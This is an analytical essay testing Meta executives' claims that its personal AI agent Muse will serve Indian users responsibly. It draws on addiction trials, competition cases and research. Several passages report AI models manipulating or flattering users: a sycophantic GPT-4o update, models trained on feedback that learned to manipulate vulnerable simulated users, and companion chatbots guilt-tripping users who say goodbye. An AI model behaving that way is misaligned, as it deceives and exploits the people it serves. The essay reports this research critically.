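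Critics reply that India supplies users, speech and talent while the important decisions are made elsewhere. The order of Meta's launches supports them. Hindustan Times' *Meta One launches globally* (2026) reported the worldwide release of a Meta subscription with extra AI use eight days after the agent opened only to Americans. Meta may have good reasons to try a risky agent in a small market first, and Indians may be glad it did, given the agent's early security flaws. But Wang had called India one of the few places where Meta could spread personal superintelligence "very fast".

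Critics cite Free Basics as the precedent. In 2015 Meta, then called Facebook, offered Indians free mobile access to a selection of websites that included Facebook. Zuckerberg presented it as a way to bring poor people online and asked in *The Times of India*, "Who could possibly be against this?" Opponents answered that a company should not decide which parts of the internet are free, because a startup outside the selection would struggle to compete with one inside it. In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for different content, and the company withdrew the service.

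Indians came online anyway. Reliance's mobile network Jio launched that September with free and then very cheap data for the whole internet, and hundreds of millions of people joined. Refusing Facebook's offer therefore harmed India much less than Zuckerberg had feared, though the regulator could not have known that Jio would be so cheap.

Unlike Free Basics, the Muse agent can read the open web, and Indians can choose among several free assistants. It resembles Free Basics in that Meta would decide which services it connects to most easily, and a small Indian shop that the agent handled badly might lose customers without knowing why. Language is another point of comparison. In 2017 the citizen media group Global Voices examined Free Basics in six countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and Colombia, and found that no version adequately served the languages people spoke there.

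## Is a personal AI the opposite of an app that hooks its users?

In Delhi, Wang responded to the worry about screen addiction by saying that "the whole point of personal superintelligence is the opposite", according to the transcript in Digital Watch. He said it would help people be "more active" in their lives, in pursuing their goals and in deepening their relationships.

This is a claim about what Meta intends, and Wang gave no data to support it. He could hardly have had any, since the Muse agent came out almost seven months later. He was also claiming both that people won't use the AI compulsively and that they will do more with the rest of their day. The first can be true without the second. For example, an agent that finds a venue in two minutes is hardly addictive, but its owner may use the saved hour to scroll Instagram.

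### The trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Zuckerberg had testified about the same worry the day before. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) includes a photograph of him arriving at the Los Angeles trial on 18 February. Wang began speaking in Delhi at 12:30 a.m. on 19 February, Los Angeles time.

A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley was suing Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. They showed Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had aimed to raise the time people spent on the app by double-digit percentages. He replied that Meta had since moved away from such goals.

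On 25 March the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It set damages of $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Asks Court to Toss Verdict in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). One juror said "We wanted them to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's 2025 revenue averaged about $4.2 million every 11 minutes. The company maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July.

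A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health, and that it had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children in its apps, so the case was only partly about compulsive use. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to limit under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and to restrict its AI chatbots. But *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he ordered no changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations because Meta's competitors use them too. Meta said it would appeal.

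Three weeks later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories, without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay them at least $12 billion, and perhaps $17.1 billion, over ten years. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), under-18s will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and six in the morning, unless a parent lifts the limits. They will no longer see how many likes a post has. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) adds that Meta must interrupt under-18s after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in total. It must also offer them clear ways to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed.

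Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote critics who note that this agreement also leaves infinite scroll in place. About $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. If they do, Meta's limits on teenagers would also tighten. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the states will probably have to keep the audit reports confidential.

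Lawsuits by individuals continue. In late October, Meta settled with two teenagers just as the second Los Angeles trial was starting, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). In a separate case that month, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal.

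Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager, and a verdict about one woman can't settle that. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do the most damage and that the combination matters more than any one of them. The emails matter more here because they show that time spent on the app was once an explicit target for the man who now promises the opposite.

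The states' trial also gives reason for caution about features that are supposed to reduce use. Instagram has one called "Take a Break", which nudges teenagers to close the app. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of promoting it in public although very few teenagers had turned it on. A company can truthfully say that it offers such a feature even if the feature changes hardly anyone's behaviour.

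### The same worry in India

Macron, speaking at the summit the same day as Wang, urged Modi to join the countries restricting children's access to social media. France was planning a ban for under-15s. Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said that week that the government was discussing age-based restrictions with the platforms. The government's annual Economic Survey had recommended such limits in January. In March the state of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, said it would ban social media for under-16s.

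India's 2023 data protection law deals more directly with how feeds hook children. It treats everyone under 18 as a child and prohibits companies from tracking children's behaviour or targeting advertisements at them, with some exemptions. Companies can't tailor a feed to keep a particular child watching without recording what that child watches. The same rule would seem to make it difficult to offer a personal AI to Indian teenagers, because such an AI has to keep track of its user's goals and habits.

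### How does software learn to hook people?

A social media feed can become addictive without anyone at the company wanting it to. A feed typically predicts how likely the user is to watch each available video to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the video with the highest score. Engineers test changes to this system on random groups of users and keep the ones that improve a chosen measure. If that measure is minutes of use, they keep any change that raises it, whether the change shows people better jokes or cliffhangers that keep them up until two in the morning. Small gains compound, so 50 changes that each add 1% will raise use by 64%.

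Changing the measure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per person. This is good evidence for Wang's side, because the company accepted less use for something it thought was better. But the new system counted comments and shares as signs of meaning, and people comment and share a lot when they are angry. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the change was rewarding outrage.

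Developers can make the same mistake with a language model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began to praise almost anything users told it. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests with a small share of users.

A related experiment suggests that such behaviour could be hard to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company that looked only at averages would have seen little sign of this, though real people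 might react differently from simulated ones.

### Habits and self-control

People spend hours on things they love, so heavy use alone doesn't show that something is wrong. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for two specific signs of a problem. A product is habit-forming if using it today makes people want it more tomorrow. People have a self-control problem if they use it more than they would have chosen to in advance.

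About 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their screen time for 12 weeks. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants had been using for about two and a half hours a day.

To look for habits, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour of use they avoided over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, the group still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This suggests a habit, because people without one should have gone straight back to their normal use.

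To look for self-control problems, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, without paying them to set any. Someone who always sticks to their plans has no reason to want such a tool. Most of the group set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The participants had also answered advertisements for a study of phone use, and the experiment ran during the first months of the pandemic, when people had few other ways to spend an evening. The direct results depend much less on assumptions, and they also suggest that self-control problems increase use. A company that judges its feed by minutes of use counts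 those 48 minutes as a success, although users would have chosen to avoid them.

An earlier experiment bears on Wang's second claim, that people would do more with their lives. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and others paid a random group to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections, which freed about an hour a day for the average person. People spent more time with family and friends, as Wang would hope, but also more time watching television alone. They reported being slightly happier. So freed time does make people somewhat more active, but an hour saved by an AI shouldn't be counted as a full hour of activities such as fishing.

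### Which assistant would win?

Suppose Meta tries out two designs for a personal assistant. The first gets on with each job and sends a short message when it is done. The second discusses every step, suggests related videos and ends each reply with a question. Each group of users wants five things done in a week:

| | Quiet design | Chatty design |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per person | 15 | 75 |
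| Goals achieved, out of five | 4 | 3 |

People spend five times as many minutes with the chatty design, but they achieve more of their goals with the quiet one. If Meta ranks the designs by minutes, it will release the assistant that helps less and report the higher use to its investors.

Most companies would look at both numbers, so suppose Meta gives each design one point per goal and *w* points per minute. The quiet design scores 4 + 15*w* and the chatty one 3 + 75*w*. The chatty design scores higher if 60*w* is greater than 1, meaning that Meta values an extra hour of use more than one thing its user wanted done. Wang's promise depends on *w*, which users can't see.

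Aiming to minimise the time users spend with an assistant would also be wrong. Someone learning Spanish may want an hour of conversation with their assistant, because the conversation is the goal. If the assistant sent them off to practise alone, it would reduce their screen time but teach them very little.

### What chatbots do to their users

The best-known trial of chatbot use is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as trying to cut down and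 failing.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The voices seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Talking about personal matters was associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended chat. There was no group without a chatbot, and on average people used it for little more than the five minutes required. The trial therefore can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall, or how talking to an AI for hours at a time affects them.

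*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, published by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues in December 2025, describes a larger British experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. The researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and ran randomised trials with 3,532 people. Over a month, participants found the conversations somewhat less appealing, but still showed signs of wanting to continue them. The researchers found no measurable benefit to participants' mental or social health. Gamblers and smokers often describe wanting a thing more than they enjoy it, though the effects here were far milder. Meta would have to watch for this pattern in the Muse agent, and counting daily users would not reveal it.

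Some companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, openly try to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes to such apps. In about four out of ten, the chatbot replied with something manipulative, such as telling the user they were leaving too soon, hinting at a secret it had been about to share, or acting hurt. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the most effective of these replies got people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Few people send any messages after a goodbye, so even 14 times as many is not a long conversation. People stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment.

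One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so a company can choose not to. Some users of the other apps may also welcome the companionship. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. This is the best evidence for Wang's comparison because it compares talking to an AI with passive viewing. But the research measured how people felt soon after the conversations, for a week at most, which is too short to show whether people come to depend on AI companions.

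Flattery could also hook people on a personal AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, a flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, whereas Wang hoped a personal AI would help people "show up as a better friend". Participants still rated the flattering AI as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

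Real conversations show the same conflict. *Who's in Charge?*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in January 2026, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the AI might distort someone's view of reality or take over their judgment. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle, which are among the subjects of Wang's examples. Some people had the AI write entire messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The study looked only at transcripts, so it measured the potential for harm rather than what happened to people afterwards.

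Most of this research used models that have since been replaced, and newer ones may flatter people less. None of it tested an agent that shops and books things. A chatbot's product is the conversation, so longer conversations mean more use, whereas talking to an agent is mostly work the user has to do before it can start the job. The findings therefore apply best to the conversational parts of Wang's vision, such as advice about health and friendship.

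### The agent and the video feed

Meta has since built the Muse agent, which fits Wang's answer fairly well. It can work for hours while its app is closed. If it handles a refund or a restaurant booking, the user spends less time on a screen. Heavy users pay a subscription for more computing power, so Meta can earn money from them without keeping them in the app.

But in September 2025, five months before the speech, Meta launched Vibes, an endless feed of short AI-made videos in the Meta AI app. Wang announced it himself on X. The next month, Zuckerberg told investors that people were coming back to it and that use was growing quickly. At the beginning of February 2026, about two weeks before Wang spoke in Delhi, Meta was testing a separate Vibes app.

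In Meta's defence, Vibes also has tools for making videos and altering other people's, and someone who spends an evening making an animated film is not passively staring at a screen. But in most video feeds, a small minority make videos and everyone else watches. Meta could show whether Vibes is different by publishing how much time people spend making videos and how much they spend watching them.

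Meta also experimented with chatbots that message people first. *Business Insider* reported in July 2025 that contractors were helping to train customisable chatbots to follow up on earlier conversations unprompted, and that the purpose was to bring users back. A chatbot could follow up only with someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it would not send a second follow-up if they ignored the first.

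The Muse agent makes unprompted suggestions too, and these can be much more useful. A reminder that someone has missed two training runs serves a goal they chose, while a message asking whether they have seen any good films lately mainly serves the company. Many cases will fall in between, such as a suggestion to look at a friend's new holiday photos on Instagram, which could deepen the friendship or start an hour of scrolling.

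Meta AI has become more closely tied to Meta's social feeds. When Meta introduced Muse Spark in April, it said that the assistant's answers would include Reels, photographs and posts from its other apps. A short video is often the best answer to a question about how to fold a dumpling, but it can also lead the viewer to watch another. The agent's ability to turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list makes people more likely to cook and also gives them a better reason to keep browsing Reels for recipes.

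Fortune concluded in August 2025 that, despite its talk of superintelligence, Meta was still mostly betting on personalised products that "keep billions scrolling". The Muse agent is an exception. But Meta added the agent without replacing its feeds, so even if the agent never tried to hook its users, that wouldn't show that the company had stopped wanting people to scroll.

### How could Meta find out?

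Comparing people who use the agent with people who don't would prove little, because someone who signs up for an AI that organises their life may already be unusually organised. Meta would need an experiment, which the waiting list in India makes easy. Meta could give access to a random half of the people on the list and, after six months, compare them with the half still waiting.

It should measure the time both groups spend watching feeds in any app, since an agent that moved an hour from TikTok to Reels would look bad in Meta's own data but make no difference to the user. It should also ask everyone at the start to write down a few goals, then check later how many they have reached and how often they see their friends. To test whether users have formed a habit, Meta could borrow from Allcott and colleagues by paying some of them to stop using the agent for three weeks and recording how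 much they use it afterwards. It could also ask them whether they missed the agent because it was useful or because they felt uneasy without it.

The experiment would have to be large, but not by Meta's standards. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × *s*² / *d*² people, where *s* is the standard deviation (how much people differ from one another) and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose daily viewing has a standard deviation of 60 minutes and Meta wants to detect a fall of 3 minutes. Each group then needs 16 × 3,600 / 9, or 6,400 people. If only a quarter of those invited used the agent regularly, the average fall would shrink to 0.75 minutes and each group would need about 102,000 people, which is still a small fraction of the number who have already tried the agent.

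Researchers have already measured whether an AI adviser helps people reach a goal. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave an AI adviser on WhatsApp to a random group of small-business owners in Kenya. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on their sales and profits. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Counting their messages would not have revealed these results. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed.

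Meta appears to have published no such study of the Muse agent. Zuckerberg told investors how many people had used it and what share used it every day. A daily user could be someone who reads one useful reminder each morning or someone who can't stop checking the agent.

The August settlement could produce better data about Meta's older products. It creates an independent research foundation, and Meta says it will give the foundation data from users who agree to share it, according to CyberInsider. But the research will be about teenagers' well-being, and Meta launched the Muse agent for adults only.

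## Do market incentives make Meta act responsibly?

In Delhi, Wang had no data showing that a personal AI would serve its users well, so he asked the audience to rely on Meta's incentives. According to the transcript in Digital Watch, he argued that a personal AI will know people so intimately that nobody will "hire us for the job" unless Meta does it responsibly.

This is better than a promise, because it doesn't require anyone at Meta to be sincere. But it rests on five premises:

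1. Users can tell whether the AI is safe and honest.
2. They can leave if it isn't.
3. Good rivals exist for them to go to.
4. Losing users would cost Meta more than it could gain by cutting corners.
5. The harm from a bad AI falls on its users and not on other people.

Wang talked about customers leaving and competitors winning. He didn't discuss whether customers would notice a problem or who else it might harm. The argument needs all five premises, because customers won't leave over a problem they can't see, and few will leave over one that harms only strangers.

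### Can users tell?

A shopper can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. But a driver who collects a working car from the garage can't tell whether it needed the new gearbox. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called such purchases credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), because the buyer has to take their quality on trust even after using them.

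Users can easily judge some of a personal AI's work, such as whether it booked the right restaurant, but other work is harder to check. Suppose it renews someone's home insurance for $310 when an equally good policy costs $270. The documents arrive on time and the user is pleased. To discover that they overpaid by $40, they would have to do the search they had delegated. Users also can't see what Meta does with their data on its servers.

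Competition alone doesn't keep sellers of credence goods honest. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 28% recommended treatment. Dentists with short waiting times were more likely to do so. A dentist with few bookings has more reason to please patients, but also to sell them unnecessary treatment.

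Users do get help from experts. Security researchers found serious flaws in the Muse agent within weeks, and journalists reported the stray messages that had alarmed Meta's employees. One such report can inform millions of people who would never have noticed the problem themselves. So a weaker version of the first premise is true, namely that somebody can often spot a problem and may publish it. But outsiders can attack the agent with a malicious web page much more easily than they can inspect how Meta handles its records.

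### What would a user lose by leaving?

Suppose a man has used the Muse agent for two years. It has stored his daughter's allergies, which clients prefer a phone call, and why he gave up his last three exercise plans. He has connected it to a dozen services, adjusted its permissions for each, and corrected it a few hundred times. If he moves to a competitor's agent, he may be able to take a list of facts with him, but the new agent will probably make mistakes he had trained the old one to avoid.

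Economists call this a switching cost. If he needs ten hours to set up the new agent, values his time at $20 an hour, and expects its early mistakes to cost him another $100, switching costs him $300. If the better agent is worth an extra $5 a month to him, he needs five years to recover that. He will probably stay, and Meta could let its service become somewhat worse without losing him.

On his first day, the same man could have left without losing anything. Meta's incentive to treat him well is therefore strongest when he is deciding whether to sign up, and weakens as the agent accumulates information about him. The economist Paul Klemperer showed in the 1980s that companies in markets like this have reason to offer new customers bargains and profit from them later.

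Data portability rules can make switching easier. European law lets people take the personal data they have given one company to another, although regulators have interpreted this to exclude what the first company inferred from it. India's 2023 data protection law contains no such right. A language model can also write out the information it has about its user for another model to read, so switching could become quite easy if Meta allowed it.

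Wang has seen customers leave over trust. After Meta bought nearly half of Scale, Google and OpenAI said they would look for other data labellers. But both were large companies that could see the conflict of interest and had alternatives.

### WhatsApp's data and the Indian courts

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, Zuckerberg said Facebook had no plans to change how WhatsApp used people's data. On 25 August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share information such as phone numbers with Facebook, partly to make advertisements more relevant. Indian users had 30 days to opt out, according to *The WhatsApp Privacy Saga (Part 1)* (sflc_admin, 2016).

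Two students challenged the policy in the Delhi High Court, which largely upheld it. The students then went to the Supreme Court. Legally India's *Supreme Court hears the WhatsApp-Facebook Data Sharing Case* describes an April 2017 hearing about whether five judges could take the case, which also concerned contact lists and profile pictures. As of February 2023, the judges had still not decided the case.

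By then WhatsApp had changed its policy again. In January 2021 it told users to accept new terms on sharing data with Facebook or lose access to their accounts. Many were angry, and Telegram announced that it had gained 25 million users in three days. WhatsApp postponed the deadline and later dropped the threat. The protest got people more time, which is some evidence for Wang's argument, but WhatsApp kept the new terms and most of its users.

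In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India ruled that Meta had abused its dominant position by making Indians accept the new terms. It fined the company ₹213 crore, about $25 million, which is a little over an hour of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate. It also barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising. An appeals tribunal upheld the fine in November 2025 but lifted the ban. The dispute then went to the Supreme Court. On 3 February 2026, 16 days before Wang asked Indians to trust Meta's incentives, Chief Justice Surya Kant warned Meta that it could not play with Indians' privacy.

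The court has since received a broader complaint. Choudhury reports in *Supreme Court seeks response from Centre, Meta* that the court asked the government and Meta to respond to a petition for national rules on recommendation algorithms, compulsive-use features and data profiling on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp.

A personal AI should be easier to leave than WhatsApp, because its owner doesn't have to persuade their friends to leave too. But WhatsApp is a bad precedent for promises about advertising, since Facebook changed its position about two and a half years after announcing that it would buy the company.

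### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Wang was right to call AI "a competitive space". Indians can choose between ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and several others. But four months before the speech, Meta had announced that it would remove rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp.

Businesses connect their software to WhatsApp through an interface that Meta controls. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned companies from using this interface if AI was the main service they offered. Pinsent Masons notes that customer support was still allowed, so an airline could keep its chatbot. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia had until 15 January 2026 to leave. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy at the European Commission, said that only Meta AI remained after that date (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*,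 2026).

Italy's competition authority acted first. In December 2025 it imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent damage during an investigation. They covered the country's 37 million WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month for the rest of the European Economic Area.

On 4 March 2026 Meta let the competitors back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee was "in practice equivalent to the previous access ban", and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has issued an interim order like this only once before under the current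 rules, against the chip maker Broadcom. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue, or about $20 billion based on 2025 figures.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The Commission has since published its full decision, in which it rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee gave them meaningful access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The main investigation is still open, so the finding that Meta broke the law is provisional.

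The Brazilian case followed a similar course. The companies behind Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to the competition authority, CADE, on 21 November 2025 (CADE (2026)). In January CADE's investigators suspended the new terms. Meta appealed, arguing that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's infrastructure, but in March CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension. A federal judge also rejected a challenge by Meta, writing that a ban on competing chatbots would give Meta AI an "artificial monopoly" inside WhatsApp (CADE).

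Meta then tried to charge for each message the chatbots sent, arguing that CADE had only forbidden it to exclude them and that the price was reasonable. In April CADE ruled that the charges broke its order and upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais, roughly $50,000, until Meta fully complied (CADE). The fine is small compared with the value to Meta of keeping competitors out of one of WhatsApp's largest markets.

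Meta's best defence is that people don't need WhatsApp to reach another assistant. Anyone can quickly install ChatGPT, and 100 million Indians were using it each week in February. PYMNTS reports that the final European ruling will depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to competitors. Access may not be indispensable to OpenAI, but a small company without a famous app has more to lose. Meta made its own agent available through WhatsApp, presumably because people already use it.

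The third premise holds because good rivals exist. But a company that fears losing users can either improve its product or make its rivals harder to reach. Meta has done both, though Wang mentioned only improving the product.

### Two policies on AI and advertising

Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2025. Even if all of the 10 million people who had tried the Muse agent by October paid $20 a month, the total would be $2.4 billion a year, or 1.2% of that revenue. Subscriptions may become important later, but for now losing all of these users would barely affect Meta's finances, whereas a small improvement in its advertising is worth a great deal.

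Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its older assistant, Meta AI, to help determine which advertisements and recommendations people see (Roytburg (2025)). Someone who chats about hiking, for example, may start seeing advertisements for boots. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu (2025)), the revised Facebook privacy policy covers people's prompts, the AI's responses, the actions they request and their feedback. It also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation in this way. It exempted the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first, but not India. Users who were not exempt could opt out only by avoiding the assistant.

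The terms for the Muse agent are much better. Meta (2026) says that its advertising systems don't receive people's conversations with the agent or the data on their virtual machines. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that the product contains no advertisements. Meta's promise about data doesn't cover the training of its models, which users have to opt out of separately.

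| | Meta AI assistant | Muse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations used to choose advertisements | Yes, since December 2025, except on sensitive topics and in some countries | No |
| Available in India | Yes | Waiting list only |

Indians can therefore use the assistant that supplies information to Meta's advertising business, but not the agent that keeps information from it. Where both are available, people may easily confuse them, because both come from Meta, run on Muse models and answer in WhatsApp. But a question about running shoes can affect the advertisements a user sees only if they ask the assistant.

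The promise about the Muse agent also doesn't cover purchases that shops report to Meta. Many shops report their sales to Meta to see whether their advertisements work. If the agent buys boots from one of these shops, Meta's advertising systems might receive a record of the purchase from the shop, even though the agent shared nothing. Meta could close this gap by promising not to use any of the agent's purchases for advertising, whoever reports them.

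### When does cutting corners pay?

Suppose Meta finds a flaw in the agent shortly before a launch. Fixing it would cost $50 million in delays. If Meta launches anyway, there is a 10% chance that the public will find out, which would cost the company $300 million in lost business and fines. The expected loss is $30 million, so launching is more profitable. If the chance of discovery were 30%, the expected loss would be $90 million and Meta would do better to fix the flaw. Wang's argument works only if the expected loss from discovery is greater than the cost of the fix.

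Reuters reported in November 2025 on internal documents in which Meta's staff had made a similar comparison. In one from late 2024, they projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another, they estimated that the legally riskiest scam advertisements brought in $3.5 billion every six months and noted that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view, that the 10% estimate was rough and too broad, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half. The documents don't prove that Meta wanted the scams, but they do show that it could earn more from harming its users than it expected to pay for doing so, which is the opposite of what Wang's fourth premise requires.

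The Cambridge Analytica affair is another test, because it damaged public trust in the company more than anything else in its history. In March 2018 newspapers reported that a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. A campaign urged people to delete their accounts, but Facebook's daily users still grew by 9% that year and its revenue by 37%.

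The company's value fell by about $119 billion in a day that July because investors were reacting to a forecast of slower growth and higher costs. Facebook's finance chief said that giving people more choices about privacy might be one reason for the slower growth. So some of the pressure on Meta came from investors who disliked what responsible behaviour might cost.

Legal penalties came more slowly but cost Meta more. American regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Souza (2026), in *A multa bilionária da Meta após tribunal considerar que empresa ‘enganou’ usuários*, links a further fine of billions in October 2026 to the same affair, after a court found that the company had misled its users. Penalties that large could change Meta's incentives, though an executive deciding whether to delay a launch may not worry much about a judgment ten years away.

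### Harm to people who aren't customers

Cambridge Analytica got its data from a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook estimated that it had exposed the data of up to 87 million, most of them friends of those who installed it. These friends had never used the app, so they couldn't have protected their data by refusing it.

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. A company doesn't lose business by causing one, because its customer is satisfied and the person harmed has no business to withdraw. The customer may even benefit. Meta gives "selling a car for more" as an example of what the Muse agent can do. If the agent gets a higher price by not mentioning a worn gearbox, the seller will be happy and may recommend the agent to friends, while the buyer, who isn't Meta's customer, pays for the gearbox.

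In July, Meta's new image models let people use AI to edit photographs others had posted publicly on Instagram. Meta didn't require explicit permission from the people who had posted them, and many Instagram users were outraged, according to Fortune (2026). They could complain as users of a Meta product, but a party guest whose private news the agent passes to a caterer may have no relationship with Meta and may never learn that an agent was involved.

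Most of the gravest risks of AI are to people other than the user. If a criminal used a Muse model to attack a hospital's computers, patients would suffer whether or not they used Meta's apps, while the criminal would be satisfied with the model. Under Wang's argument, Meta's only reasons to prevent such harm are the fear of scandal, lawsuits and regulation, and its employees' consciences.

### What has competition done for users?

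Wang's supporters can still make a good case that competition helps make Meta act responsibly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all made major model announcements in the first week of September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Any of them would risk losing users to the others if people were afraid to use its product.

AI companies also compete over trust. In February 2026, the month Wang spoke, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials promising that Claude would have none. Anthropic evidently believed that an ad-free product would attract customers. Seven months later, Meta launched an agent without ads.

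Meta promoted Muse largely as an agent people could trust. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, presented it as safe, secure, private and under the user's control. The National (2026) notes that critics had faulted Meta's earlier products on all of these points. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes the launch as a bet that people will be more willing to adopt agents they can trust. If Meta had thought nobody cared whether the agent was trustworthy, it probably wouldn't have paid to build and run separate virtual machines and a second agent that checks every action.

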